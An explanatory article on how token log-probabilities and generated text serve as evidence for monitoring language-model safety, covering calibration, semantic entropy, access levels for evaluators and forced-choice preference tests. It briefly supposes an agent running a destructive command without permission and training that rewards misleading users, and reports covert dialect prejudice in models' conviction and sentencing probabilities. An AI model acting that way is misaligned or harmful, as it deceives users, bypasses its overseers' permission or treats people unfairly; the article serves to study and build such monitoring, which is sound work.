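# Token log-probabilities and generated text as evidence for monitoring the safety of language models

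## What does a token probability record that the text does not?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one small piece at a time. Before each piece, the model computes a probability for every piece that could come next. A sampling program then draws one piece and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation. The program normally discards the probabilities, so the reader sees only the text.

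Safety monitoring is the practice of inspecting a system's inputs, outputs or computations for signs of harm. The monitor may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, and most monitors work from text. The discarded token probabilities can also show that a model nearly gave a different answer, or that it would give a dangerous one only rarely. They can mislead, because each probability is for a particular string of characters, while the aim of monitoring is usually to judge what a reply means or does.

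### From context to token

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, a word or part of a word. The vocabulary is fixed and large: Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, give 151,643 tokens for Qwen, a family of openly released models. At each step the network takes in the context, meaning every token so far (instructions, the user's question, whatever the model has already written), and returns one raw score per vocabulary entry. This score is the logit. Logits can be any real number, positive or negative, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

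pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own distribution. Since an exponential is never zero, softmax gives every token some probability, even one that would be absurd in that position.

The log-probability, or log-prob, is the natural logarithm of pᵢ. A probability of 1 has a log-prob of 0, a probability of 0.5 has −0.69, and a probability of 0.01 has −4.61. Engineers prefer to add log-probs because multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens soon gives a number too small for a computer to store accurately.

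The sampler now draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the context, and the network runs again. One complete reply produced this way, including any reasoning before the answer, is called a rollout. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token instead of drawing one, so in theory a prompt has one fixed reply. On real servers, small numerical differences can change that reply. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* warns that determinism is not guaranteed even when the caller fixes the random seed.

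The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before that token. If a model writes four tokens at probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the sequence has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324. Its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' natural logarithms, −0.693 − 0.223 − 0.105 − 0.105, or about −1.13. Longer sequences tend to have lower probabilities even when each token is likely. A hundred tokens at 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.00003, so analysts often use the average log-probability per token to compare texts of different lengths.

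### What a single draw hides

In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) asked models to complete sentences whose wording determines the correct probabilities of the possible answers. In one, Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model has to fill in the colour of the marble he takes out. The correct probability of "red" is 50.2%, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave it 99.7%.

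The word "red" looks the same in a completion whether the model gave it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. The difference matters when an agent chooses between running a destructive command and asking for permission. If the probability of asking was 0.51, the safe choice was little better than a coin toss, and the next user with the same request may get the destructive command.

Less extreme cases are more common. In OpenAI's archived tutorial *Using logprobs* (2023), a model sorts headlines into Technology, Politics, Sports or Art. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, GPT-4o-mini answered "Art" with a probability of 97.23%, and "Sports" had 1.39%. For a headline about a new smartphone, it answered "Technology" with a probability of practically 100%. Each answer is a single word, so only the log-probs show that the first headline was less clear-cut for the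 model. Whether a high probability also means a correct answer is a separate question.

### Temperature and truncation

Operators rarely sample from the model's unmodified distribution. Dividing the logits by the temperature T is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, setting T = 0.5 squares them to 0.81 and 0.01, which rescale to about 0.988 and 0.012. The less likely token then appears about once in 82 replies instead of once in ten. At T = 2, the original probabilities would become 0.75 and 0.25. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

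Truncation is harsher because it sets some tokens' probabilities to zero. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that text drawn from the full distribution of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, tended to become incoherent. They attributed this to the tail, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up often enough to derail a passage. Their remedy, nucleus or top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, excludes the rest and rescales the probabilities that remain. If four candidates have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 and p = 0.9, the first three are rescaled to about 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11, and the fourth drops to zero. Top-k sampling does the same with a fixed number of tokens. In the top-k formula given in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*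 (2022), a token outside the set has a sampling probability of exactly zero, so it can never appear at that position, however many replies are sampled.

A reported log-prob may come from either the distribution that the network computes or the one that the sampler uses. By default, vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, returns log-probs from the raw output, before temperature and any penalty on repeated words. Its "processed" mode returns them after all such changes. In the 0.9/0.1 example, the minority token has a raw log-prob of −2.30 and, at temperature 0.5, a processed one of −4.41. Under top-p at 0.9, its processed log-prob is minus infinity, because the majority token alone reaches the 0.9 threshold.

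Whether to use processed or raw values depends on what is being monitored. Processed values give the rate at which the deployed system writes a token under its present settings. Raw values describe the model before those settings are applied, which matters if another customer may run it at a higher temperature. Confusing the two can cause false alarms or false reassurance. For example, an operator can ban a token, and OpenAI's interface lets callers add a bias of −100 to a token's logit, which should have that effect. A monitor that reads raw log-probs may then find a high probability for a banned token that the system can never write.

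### The written token, its alternatives and a supplied text

The simplest record stores one number per token, the log-probability of the token the model generated. It shows how likely each generated token was and where in a reply the probabilities dropped, but not which other tokens were likely. If a token had a probability of 0.4, most of the remaining 0.6 may have been on one alternative or spread across fifty unlikely ones.

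That requires the probabilities of alternative tokens at the same position. APIs that return them usually include only the k most likely tokens, and OpenAI's reference page sets the maximum at 20. The same answer can begin with different tokens, whose probabilities then need to be added together. Lovering and colleagues summed the probabilities of "red" and "Red", each with and without a leading space, to get the probability of the colour. It is harder to correct for a first token that can begin opposite replies. "I" opens both "I can't help with that" and "I have attached the file", so a high probability on "I" does not show whether the model will refuse.

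In forced scoring, the evaluator supplies a text instead of having the model write one. The evaluator places the text after the prompt and reads the probability that the model assigns to each of its tokens. By the chain rule, the product of these probabilities is the probability that the model would have written exactly this text. An evaluator can therefore score a confidential document, or a harmful reply from another model, without waiting for the model to produce it. vLLM provides this through its "prompt logprobs" feature. The score covers only one wording. A 200-token reply may have a tiny probability while thousands of equally improbable paraphrases add up to a real risk.

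### What sampling could find out anyway

For a fixed context, unlimited sampling would reveal everything the log-probs contain. If someone samples repeatedly from the same context and counts the tokens, the frequencies converge on the probabilities. Price and colleagues note that a single sampled token is an estimate of the full distribution, with 1 for the token drawn and 0 for all others. The estimate is correct on average but very noisy, with a relative variance equal to the number of possible tokens minus one. Log-probs give the same quantity with most of the noise removed.

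Token probabilities can be estimated from repeated samples of text if the sampler does not truncate. If the temperature T is known and above zero, the analyst can raise the observed frequencies to the power T and rescale them to recover the original distribution. Truncation and greedy decoding discard information that raw log-probs retain, and no amount of text from that system can replace it.

So log-probs mainly reduce the number of replies needed, and the size of the reduction depends on the question. Ten replies are enough to tell the two marble models apart, because a model at 50.2% writes "red" ten times in a row about once in a thousand attempts, while GPT-4o at 99.7% does so 97% of the time. "Sports", at 1.39%, would appear on average once in 72 replies, and estimating its probability with a standard error of a tenth of its value would take around 7,000. One request with log-probs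 returns the figure directly. The saving is larger still for much rarer events, and whole replies raise other difficulties.

Theorists make the same distinction between a sampling oracle, which returns draws from a distribution, and an evaluation oracle, which returns the probability of any given item. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the evaluation oracle as more powerful. Price and colleagues quantify the difference for one task, estimating the distance between two models' distributions over n-token texts to within an error ε. The number of queries grows as n/ε² with logits, while their best method using only samples needs about n²K/ε², where K is the largest number of tokens possible at any position. They prove that any method using only samples needs a factor of roughly K, but leave open whether the extra factor of n is also necessary.

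Real log-probs are slightly noisy too. When the same group repeatedly sent identical prefixes to five Qwen models, the returned probabilities varied between calls. With two of the three arithmetic routines they tried, the probabilities varied only when the server was handling other requests in the same batch. This noise was far smaller than sampling noise, and averaging repeated calls reduces it.

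The other advantage is that a monitor can read log-probs from a single transcript. Resampling requires the same model and the same context, and both may be gone after an incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) point out in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that providers update models silently and that the document stores a system retrieves from change. If the operator saved log-probs with the reply, they remain available after these changes.

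When a model reasons before it answers, the fixed context for the answer's log-prob includes the chain of thought. If that reasoning ends with "so the answer is B", the token "B" may well have a probability near 1, even if half of all rollouts would have reached C. The log-prob is accurate, but it measures the probability of B given that one chain of thought, which is probably narrower than what the monitor wanted to know. To estimate how often the model answers B to the original question, the monitor has to sample many chains of thought.

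### Outputs, activations and who sees them

Log-probs, like text, are outputs of the network. They differ from activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers, which Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) defines as the internal states that arise while the model produces its output. The last layer's activations determine the logits, but much information is lost on the way. If the activations encode a feature of the network's situation that has no bearing on the next token, the log-probs at that position don't reflect it. A probe, a small classifier that reads activations, might still detect it, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that researchers have turned such probes into working safety monitors.

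Monitoring a model's activations does not always detect more than monitoring its output. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared methods for catching false answers and found that confidence computed from the output matched or beat activation probes in every model above 410 million parameters, which is small by current standards. The probes' one advantage was that they could give a warning before the model had written anything.

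The data a monitor can use depends largely on who it works for. The developer holds the weights and can in principle record everything, though Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that activations are short-lived and that operators rarely store them. A company that builds a product on someone else's model has its own prompts, the replies and logs of tool use, plus log-probs if the provider offers them for that model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators mostly query the model and read its output, sometimes with the chain of thought. It classes log-probs as a deeper, "grey-box" form of access. Even comparatively generous access may centre on text. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator,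 access to their most capable internal models with raw chains of thought. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names logits, along with activations and gradients, as part of adequate access, but Apollo Research points out that this passage concerns a developer's in-house evaluators.

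## Do token probabilities show how confident a model is?

If a monitor receives log-probs, their obvious use is to measure the model's confidence. When a model answers a medical question with a token at probability 0.95, this means a 95% chance that the answer is right only if the model's answers at 0.95 are right about 95% of the time. To check this, someone has to mark a large set of answers and compare the share that are right with the model's probabilities.

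### Calibration and expected calibration error

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence near 0.8 are correct. Calibration depends on the set of questions, so the same model may be well calibrated on trivia and overconfident in algebra.

The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts the answers into bins by confidence and takes the gap between average confidence and share correct in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

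ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here is an invented example with 200 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 50 | 0.55 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 50 | 0.75 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.95 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.125. The model is overconfident because its confidence exceeds its accuracy in every bin, but the ECE alone does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

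A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence is useless to a monitor. The model in the table got 135 of 200 answers right, or 67.5%. If it had given every answer a confidence of 0.675, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone find the mistakes. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Here it is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, and the constant 0.675 would score 0.5, the same as guessing. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor separation. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25.

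### Confidence in a token and confidence in a claim

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and replies "Paris" with probability 0.40, "It is Paris" with 0.35 and "Lyon" with 0.25. The first two replies mean the same thing, so the probability that the model answers Paris is 0.75. A monitor that used only the probability of the most likely string, 0.40, would greatly underestimate the model's confidence in that answer.

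Averaging token probabilities can also overstate a model's confidence. Suppose a model writes "The capital of France is Paris", giving each of the predictable first five words a probability of 0.99 and "Paris" a probability of 0.5. The average log-prob per token then corresponds to a probability of 0.88, although the answer itself had a probability of only 0.5. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) describes the underlying problem in general terms. A model outputs one distribution over the whole vocabulary, whereas a continuation is either valid or not, and several valid continuations must share the probability between them. The paper proposes adjusting the odds of the raw token probability by the shape of the distribution around it.

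A better-tested fix is semantic entropy, described in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). The method is designed to detect what the paper calls confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may name one variant of the KRAS protein in one reply and a different variant in the next.

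The method has three steps. The analyst samples several answers to the same question (ten in the main experiments) and records their token probabilities. A second language model then judges whether pairs of answers entail each other in the context of the question, and answers that do go into one cluster. Finally, the analyst adds up the probabilities within each cluster c, rescales the totals to sum to 1, and computes the entropy over clusters:

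SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. In the Paris example, the entropy is 1.08 over the three strings, almost the maximum of 1.10 for three options, and 0.56 over the two meanings.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on trivia, general knowledge, life science and simple maths questions, with chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from the sequence probabilities without clustering. But the clustering can fail. When some replies gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998, the method counted these as two meanings and classified the answer as a confabulation.

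A "discrete" version ignores the log-probs and estimates each cluster's probability as its share of the sampled answers, so a cluster with seven of ten answers gets 0.7. This version did about as well as the full one, so most of the improvement seems to come from sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning, which requires only text.

### The early results, 2022 and 2023

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording because each answer is a single letter. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used this format on Anthropic's models of up to 52 billion parameters. These were base models, trained only to predict text. When the prompt listed the lettered options, the probabilities the largest model gave to the letters were close to how often those letters were correct, on a wide range of tests. Calibration improved with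 model size and with worked examples in the prompt. It also depended on the format, and replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. These results don't show whether the letter agrees with what a model would write in full.

For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True). The model writes an answer, then the evaluator shows it the question and that answer with the options "True" and "False". The probability the model assigns to "True" is its confidence score. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 0.5. With twenty examples it became fairly well calibrated, and answers that scored above 0.5 were much more likely to be correct than the average answer. They also trained an extra output to estimate P(IK), the probability that the model can answer a question, before it has written anything.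 After training on trivia, this output separated answerable from unanswerable trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.864, but its AUROC was only 0.606 on a task of completing passages of text.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes two calibration plots that researchers still cite. Both plot the log-probs of the letters A to D against accuracy on part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Before post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, GPT-4's curve lay close to the diagonal that marks perfect calibration. The curve moved away from the diagonal after post-training, which the report says "hurts calibration significantly".

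Kadavath and colleagues had already seen this in a model tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people are likely to prefer. They largely fixed the problem on three tests by recomputing the model's probabilities at a temperature of 2.5, which lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.86 when there are two options. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct.

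The size of the distortion also varies between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave its answers to medical licensing questions an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right. For its predecessor, GPT-3.5, only 55% of answers with a similar probability were right. A threshold that works for one model can be almost worthless for another, so a monitor has to reset it whenever the model changes.

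### Why post-training distorts the probabilities

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, 2025) is the broadest recent measurement. It reports over 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of maths problems. The researchers sampled 50 replies to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. This share estimates the total probability of all wordings of that answer, so the experiments test the model's own distribution without reading log-probabilities directly.

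Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whether they replied in one word or in a full sentence. Small base models were as well calibrated as large ones, unlike in the multiple-choice tests of 2022. Many of the post-trained versions were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. The study also compared three relatives of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The version trained with supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token prediction on example dialogues, was still fairly well calibrated. The version then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies, was significantly miscalibrated.

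The likely reason is the training objective. Suppose that, judging from the training data, answer A to a question is right with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that followed. The average penalty is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives A a probability of exactly 0.7, and it rises to 1.39 if the model gives A 0.99. If the model is instead rewarded for correct answers and writes A with probability q, its expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model to write A every time, and its probability for A no longer reflects the 0.7 chance that A is right.

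Nakkiran and colleagues prove a general form of the first half of this argument. A model is perfectly calibrated on meanings if and only if no adjustment based on its own confidence would lower its prediction loss. One such adjustment is to shift some probability away from the most likely answer whenever the model's confidence is 70%. They also conjecture, with partial proofs, that pretraining removes errors of this kind if the corrections are easy to learn. The experiments fit this conjecture well. The theory implies that nothing in the objective keeps reward-trained models calibrated, but not that they must be miscalibrated.

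### Openings, odds and random numbers

Some of the sharpest probabilities in post-trained models have almost nothing to do with being right. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, looked at the first word of replies to maths problems, usually something like "First", "Let" or "To". They ranked the 20 likeliest openings for each problem, forced the model to begin with a given one, and let it finish normally. The table shows the results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems:

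| Model | Probability of top opening | Correct with top opening | Correct with 20th opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.653 | 87.69% | 85.41% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.773 | 92.48% | 90.25% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.974 | 96.39% | 90.13% |
| Gemma4-31B-it | 0.995 | 96.66% | 96.63% |

Gemma4-31B-it, the instruction-tuned version of a Google model, gave its most probable opening about three million times the probability of the 20th, yet the 20th led to a correct answer just as often. In the base version of the same model, the probabilities were less concentrated but more informative, since accuracy fell from 70.01% with the first opening to 55.30% with the 20th. This comparison can't show which stage of post-training caused the difference, but Kim and No observed the top opening's probability rising during reinforcement learning on verifiable answers (RLVR), in which a program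 checks the result and issues the reward. The algorithm gives every token in a successful reply the same credit, so a stock opening is reinforced even when the later tokens were responsible for the success, and the most common opening is reinforced most often.

Token probabilities can also be compared with odds stated in the prompt. Lovering and colleagues, whose marble example was the one in which GPT-4o gave "red" 99.7%, ran 165,000 colour problems of that type, along with problems about trees, jobs and number ranges. All twelve chat models matched the correct odds less closely than a crude rule that gives 70% to the more numerous option and 30% to the other. On the colour problems, the rule's average distance from the correct distribution was 0.15, while the models' ranged from 0.30 to 0.55. Word order and even particular colours affected the results. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, tended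 to choose the first colour in the prompt when the second was white. Instruction tuning did make the log-probs more useful in one respect, by moving most of the probability onto the two colours in the prompt, which together had often received less than half from the base models.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Llama 3.1 models for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid replies per model. The base models' answers were fairly close to uniform, with a slight preference for 7, while Meta's instruction-tuned version gave 7 most of the time. They also had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that read their next-token probabilities and countered the most likely move. At 70 billion parameters, the base model's loss rate exceeded its win rate by 15 percentage points, compared with 50 for Meta's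 tuned version and 21 for the version with only supervised fine-tuning. The small gap between the base and supervised versions fits the Mistral comparison above.

A high probability does not reflect knowledge of a fact in any of these three tests. There is no correct random number, and "Let" is no truer than "First". A monitor that averages log-probs over a whole reply mixes tokens that reflect such habits of style with the few that make a claim.

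### Confidence stated in words

A monitor can also ask the model how sure it is. The reply, such as "80%", is ordinary generated text, so reading it requires no special access. Whether it is better than the token probability depends on the model's training. For base models, the token probability is better on short answers, because pretraining keeps it calibrated but doesn't train the model to report a percentage. Kadavath and colleagues tried training a model to state its chance of answering a question in steps of 10%, but saw no major gain in early experiments and went back to a numerical output.

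After RLHF, a model's stated confidence can become more reliable than its token probabilities, as in a study cited by the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). This does not show that the stated scores are accurate, because the same training had made the probabilities less reliable. In the blog post *are language models good at making predictions*, events to which GPT-4 gave an 80% chance happened about 60 to 75% of the time, and events to which it gave a 20% chance happened about 35 to 40% of the time.

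The problem persists in newer models. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested the stated confidence of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano when labelling texts. On a dataset about the humour of edited headlines, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.329 for GPT-5-mini and 0.270 for GPT-5-nano. On ratings of emotional dominance, it was 0.624 and 0.446 respectively. These labels are subjective, and models may do worse on them than on factual questions.

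Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to the observed hit rate on labelled examples, brought all four calibration errors down to 0.031 or less. Temperature scaling, which can only flatten or sharpen the scores, left errors between 0.13 and 0.35. On the humour task, however, Brier scores were still about 0.23 after Platt scaling, which for a calibrated score corresponds to confidences of around 0.37 or 0.63. The corrected scores were therefore well calibrated but did little to identify which labels were wrong.

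Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and labelled 150 factual claims from them by hand. Here too, resampling worked better than asking: discrete semantic entropy, which relies on resampling, detected false claims better than asking the model directly whether each claim was likely to be true. A version of P(True) did slightly better than semantic entropy, but only once the system discarded the most suspect fifth of the claims. A monitor that has text access and can query the model repeatedly should probably try resampling before it asks for percentages.

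### Confidence after a chain of thought

Reasoning models need separate treatment because the log-prob of the answer is conditional on the chain of thought before it. To make this precise, Nakkiran and colleagues define the probability, given the question and the reply so far, that the finished reply will reach the model's most common answer to that question. Before the first token, this probability might be 0.6. It changes as the reasoning proceeds, and by the end it is near 1 in chains that reach the common answer and near 0 in the others. The average over all chains stays at 0.6 throughout, because that is the share of chains that reach the common answer.

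The answer token will therefore often have a probability near 1 even in the 40% of chains that reach a different answer, because its probability depends on the reasoning before it. A low probability would mean that the reasoning had left the answer open, which may be worth flagging, but most wrong chains reach a definite conclusion. An evaluator can get rough readings of the answer probabilities at earlier points in the chain by cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer.

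Counting how often each final answer appears across many reasoning chains is more informative, though these frequencies are not calibrated either. On the grade-school problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often appeared only slightly more often than the others. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems, but they were overconfident on a harder set drawn mostly from competition maths. Base models were calibrated on the same kinds of problems when they had to answer without reasoning first.

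This pattern fits the theory that a model is calibrated only if it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts to write. On hard maths problems, the answer isn't available until the model has done the working. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory by training a small add-on for Qwen models to output the distribution of final answers directly from the question. The models were well calibrated where the add-on succeeded and poorly calibrated where it failed. Their step-by-step reasoning was prompted, and such reasoning is usually much shorter than that of models trained to reason, so the error figures may not apply to those models.

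There is less evidence for measures taken over a whole chain of thought. The average log-prob is easy to compute, but differences in wording make even a single sentence's probability a worse measure of confidence, as the AUROC of 0.691 for unclustered entropy suggests. The problem is probably greater for a chain of thought, which is much longer. The most promising tokens to check may be the few where the distribution is wide and the reasoning could have gone differently. Kim and No describe several training methods that concentrate on these tokens, but the methods use them to steer exploration, which does not show that a monitor could use them to find errors.

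If a model predicts whether it will answer correctly before it starts reasoning, the prediction can't simply reflect agreement with its own written reasoning. Kadavath and colleagues tested their P(IK) estimate this way on grade-school maths questions, which the model would then work through in text. The AUROC was 0.624 after training on trivia alone and 0.752 when the training also included arithmetic, programming and text completion. The estimate is useful for deciding which questions to sample repeatedly, but too weak to justify accepting an answer without further checks.

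### What low and high confidence allow a monitor to infer

Low confidence is a reason to look further, but the cause may be harmless. A model asked to name a prime number below 50 can spread its probability over fifteen correct answers, and then even semantic entropy will be high, because each answer has a different meaning. If the question has one right answer and the replies still disagree after grouping by meaning, the model is probably confabulating, and the monitor can hold the reply back or send it to a reviewer.

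High confidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the model would very likely give the same answer again under the same conditions. In the worked table, a monitor that reviewed every answer below 0.9 would read 100 answers and find 45 of the 65 mistakes. It would miss the other 20, which are in the top bin. Recalibration would lower that bin's confidence from 0.95 to 0.80, which better reflects its error rate, but would not show which 20 answers are wrong. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes a recalibration method but cautions that better calibration may lead users to trust outputs that are still incorrect.

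Errors that a model makes consistently are the worst case for monitoring. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not cover these errors, whether they come from false training data, systematic reasoning faults or training that rewards misleading the user. A model can give such a falsehood a high token probability and repeat it in every resample, so its semantic entropy is low and the monitor does not flag it. Detecting the error requires checking the claim against evidence from outside the model.

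## Do token probabilities reveal preferences the text does not state?

Researchers can check calibration only on questions that have a correct answer. They have no known correct answer to compare against when they test whether an agent would rather finish its task or ask for permission, or whether a model rates one job applicant above another. The model may refuse to discuss such choices, or describe its priorities in a way that doesn't match its decisions. Token probabilities look useful here because they give a number for every option, including the ones the model would not write. An evaluator has to show that this number depends on what the options mean, since the order and labels of the options and the wording of the question can all change it.

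### Forced choice and the order of the options

In a forced choice, the evaluator describes two outcomes, labels them A and B, and tells the model to reply with a single letter. The evaluator then reads the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" at the start of the reply and rescales them to sum to 1. If "A" has a probability of 0.63, "B" has 0.27 and all other tokens share 0.10, the rescaled preference for A is 0.70.

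Many models favour a letter or a position whatever the options are. This is called position bias or selection bias, and the standard precaution is to ask again with the options swapped. Suppose option X gets 0.7 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The model then leans towards whichever option it reads first, and an evaluator who asked only once could report either result. To combine the two readings, the evaluator converts each to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when p is 0.5:

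X listed first: ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

X listed second: ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41

If the content of X adds u to its log-odds in both orders, and position adds b when X comes first and subtracts b when it comes second, then u + b = 0.85 and u − b = −0.41. This gives u = 0.22 and b = 0.63. Log-odds of 0.22 correspond to a probability of 0.56, a slight preference for X. The position effect is almost three times as large. If the model had no preference, it would still give the first option a probability of 0.65.

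Averaging the raw probabilities gives 0.55 here, which is nearly the same. The two methods differ more when one reading is extreme. With 0.99 and 0.40, the raw average is about 0.70, but averaging log-odds gives 0.89. The higher figure is right only if position shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both orders, and two readings can't test that assumption because estimating u and b uses both of them. Swapping the options also leaves A first, so the evaluator has to change the labels as well to separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for first place.

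### Dialect and the probabilities of trait words

The strongest evidence of a preference that models don't openly state concerns race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a technique in which sociolinguists play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. They used pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standardised American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says [text] tends to be" and measured the probability that the next token would be a trait word like "intelligent" or "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race. The main set had 2,019 pairs of tweets and translations, and unpaired tweets in the two dialects gave similar results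 overall.

This design suits log-probs because each word of interest is rare. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.004 after one version of a text and 0.002 after the other, an evaluator who only counted sampled words would need around 6,000 completions of each prompt to see the difference at two standard errors. The design also compares the same word after both texts, so how common the word is in general affects both probabilities.

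The team tested twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, using adjectives from a series of studies of American stereotypes that began in 1933. The models' associations with the dialect resembled the 1933 findings about African Americans most closely and those of 2012 least. On average, the associations were even less favourable than the human stereotypes of the 1930s. "Ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" were among the five adjectives that GPT-2 and two other early models, RoBERTa and T5, associated most strongly with the dialect.

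For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the strongest associations were all positive when the prompt named African Americans and all negative when it only contained the dialect. Training on human feedback seems to have changed only the associations with the named group. On a scale from −2 to 2, their favourability was 0.22 for GPT-3, which had no such training, and 1.05 for GPT-3.5, which had. The favourability of associations with the dialect was about −1.1 for GPT-3 and −1.0 for GPT-3.5, a difference that was not significant. Larger models also showed less open prejudice and more covert prejudice.

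Hofmann and colleagues then replaced the trait words with decisions. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models gave conviction a higher probability than acquittal in 68.7% of cases with African American English and 62.1% with standardised English. In a murder case, they gave the death penalty a higher probability than a life sentence in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standardised English. These figures compare the probabilities of two outcomes and are not rates of written verdicts. The models also tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Tests with Appalachian English and noisy text indicated that a general bias against dialects or non-standard spelling could not adequately explain the stereotypes.

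The choice of prompt probably contributed as much to this discovery as the log-probs did. Covert and open associations differ because one prompt contains a dialect and the other names a group, and an evaluator with enough samples could make the same comparison from generated text. OpenAI's interface often didn't return the probabilities of all the trait words for GPT-4, so the team had to modify its method in some experiments. The newest model tested was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the size of the effect in current assistants would have to be measured again. Evaluators can use the same design with any model that returns log-probs, and with other pairs of texts that differ in one feature.

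### Utilities fitted to many choices

A single forced choice shows little about a model's priorities. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, which ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. They worked from sampled letters rather than log-probabilities. In most experiments, they ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1, in both orders, and used the share of replies that chose each outcome.

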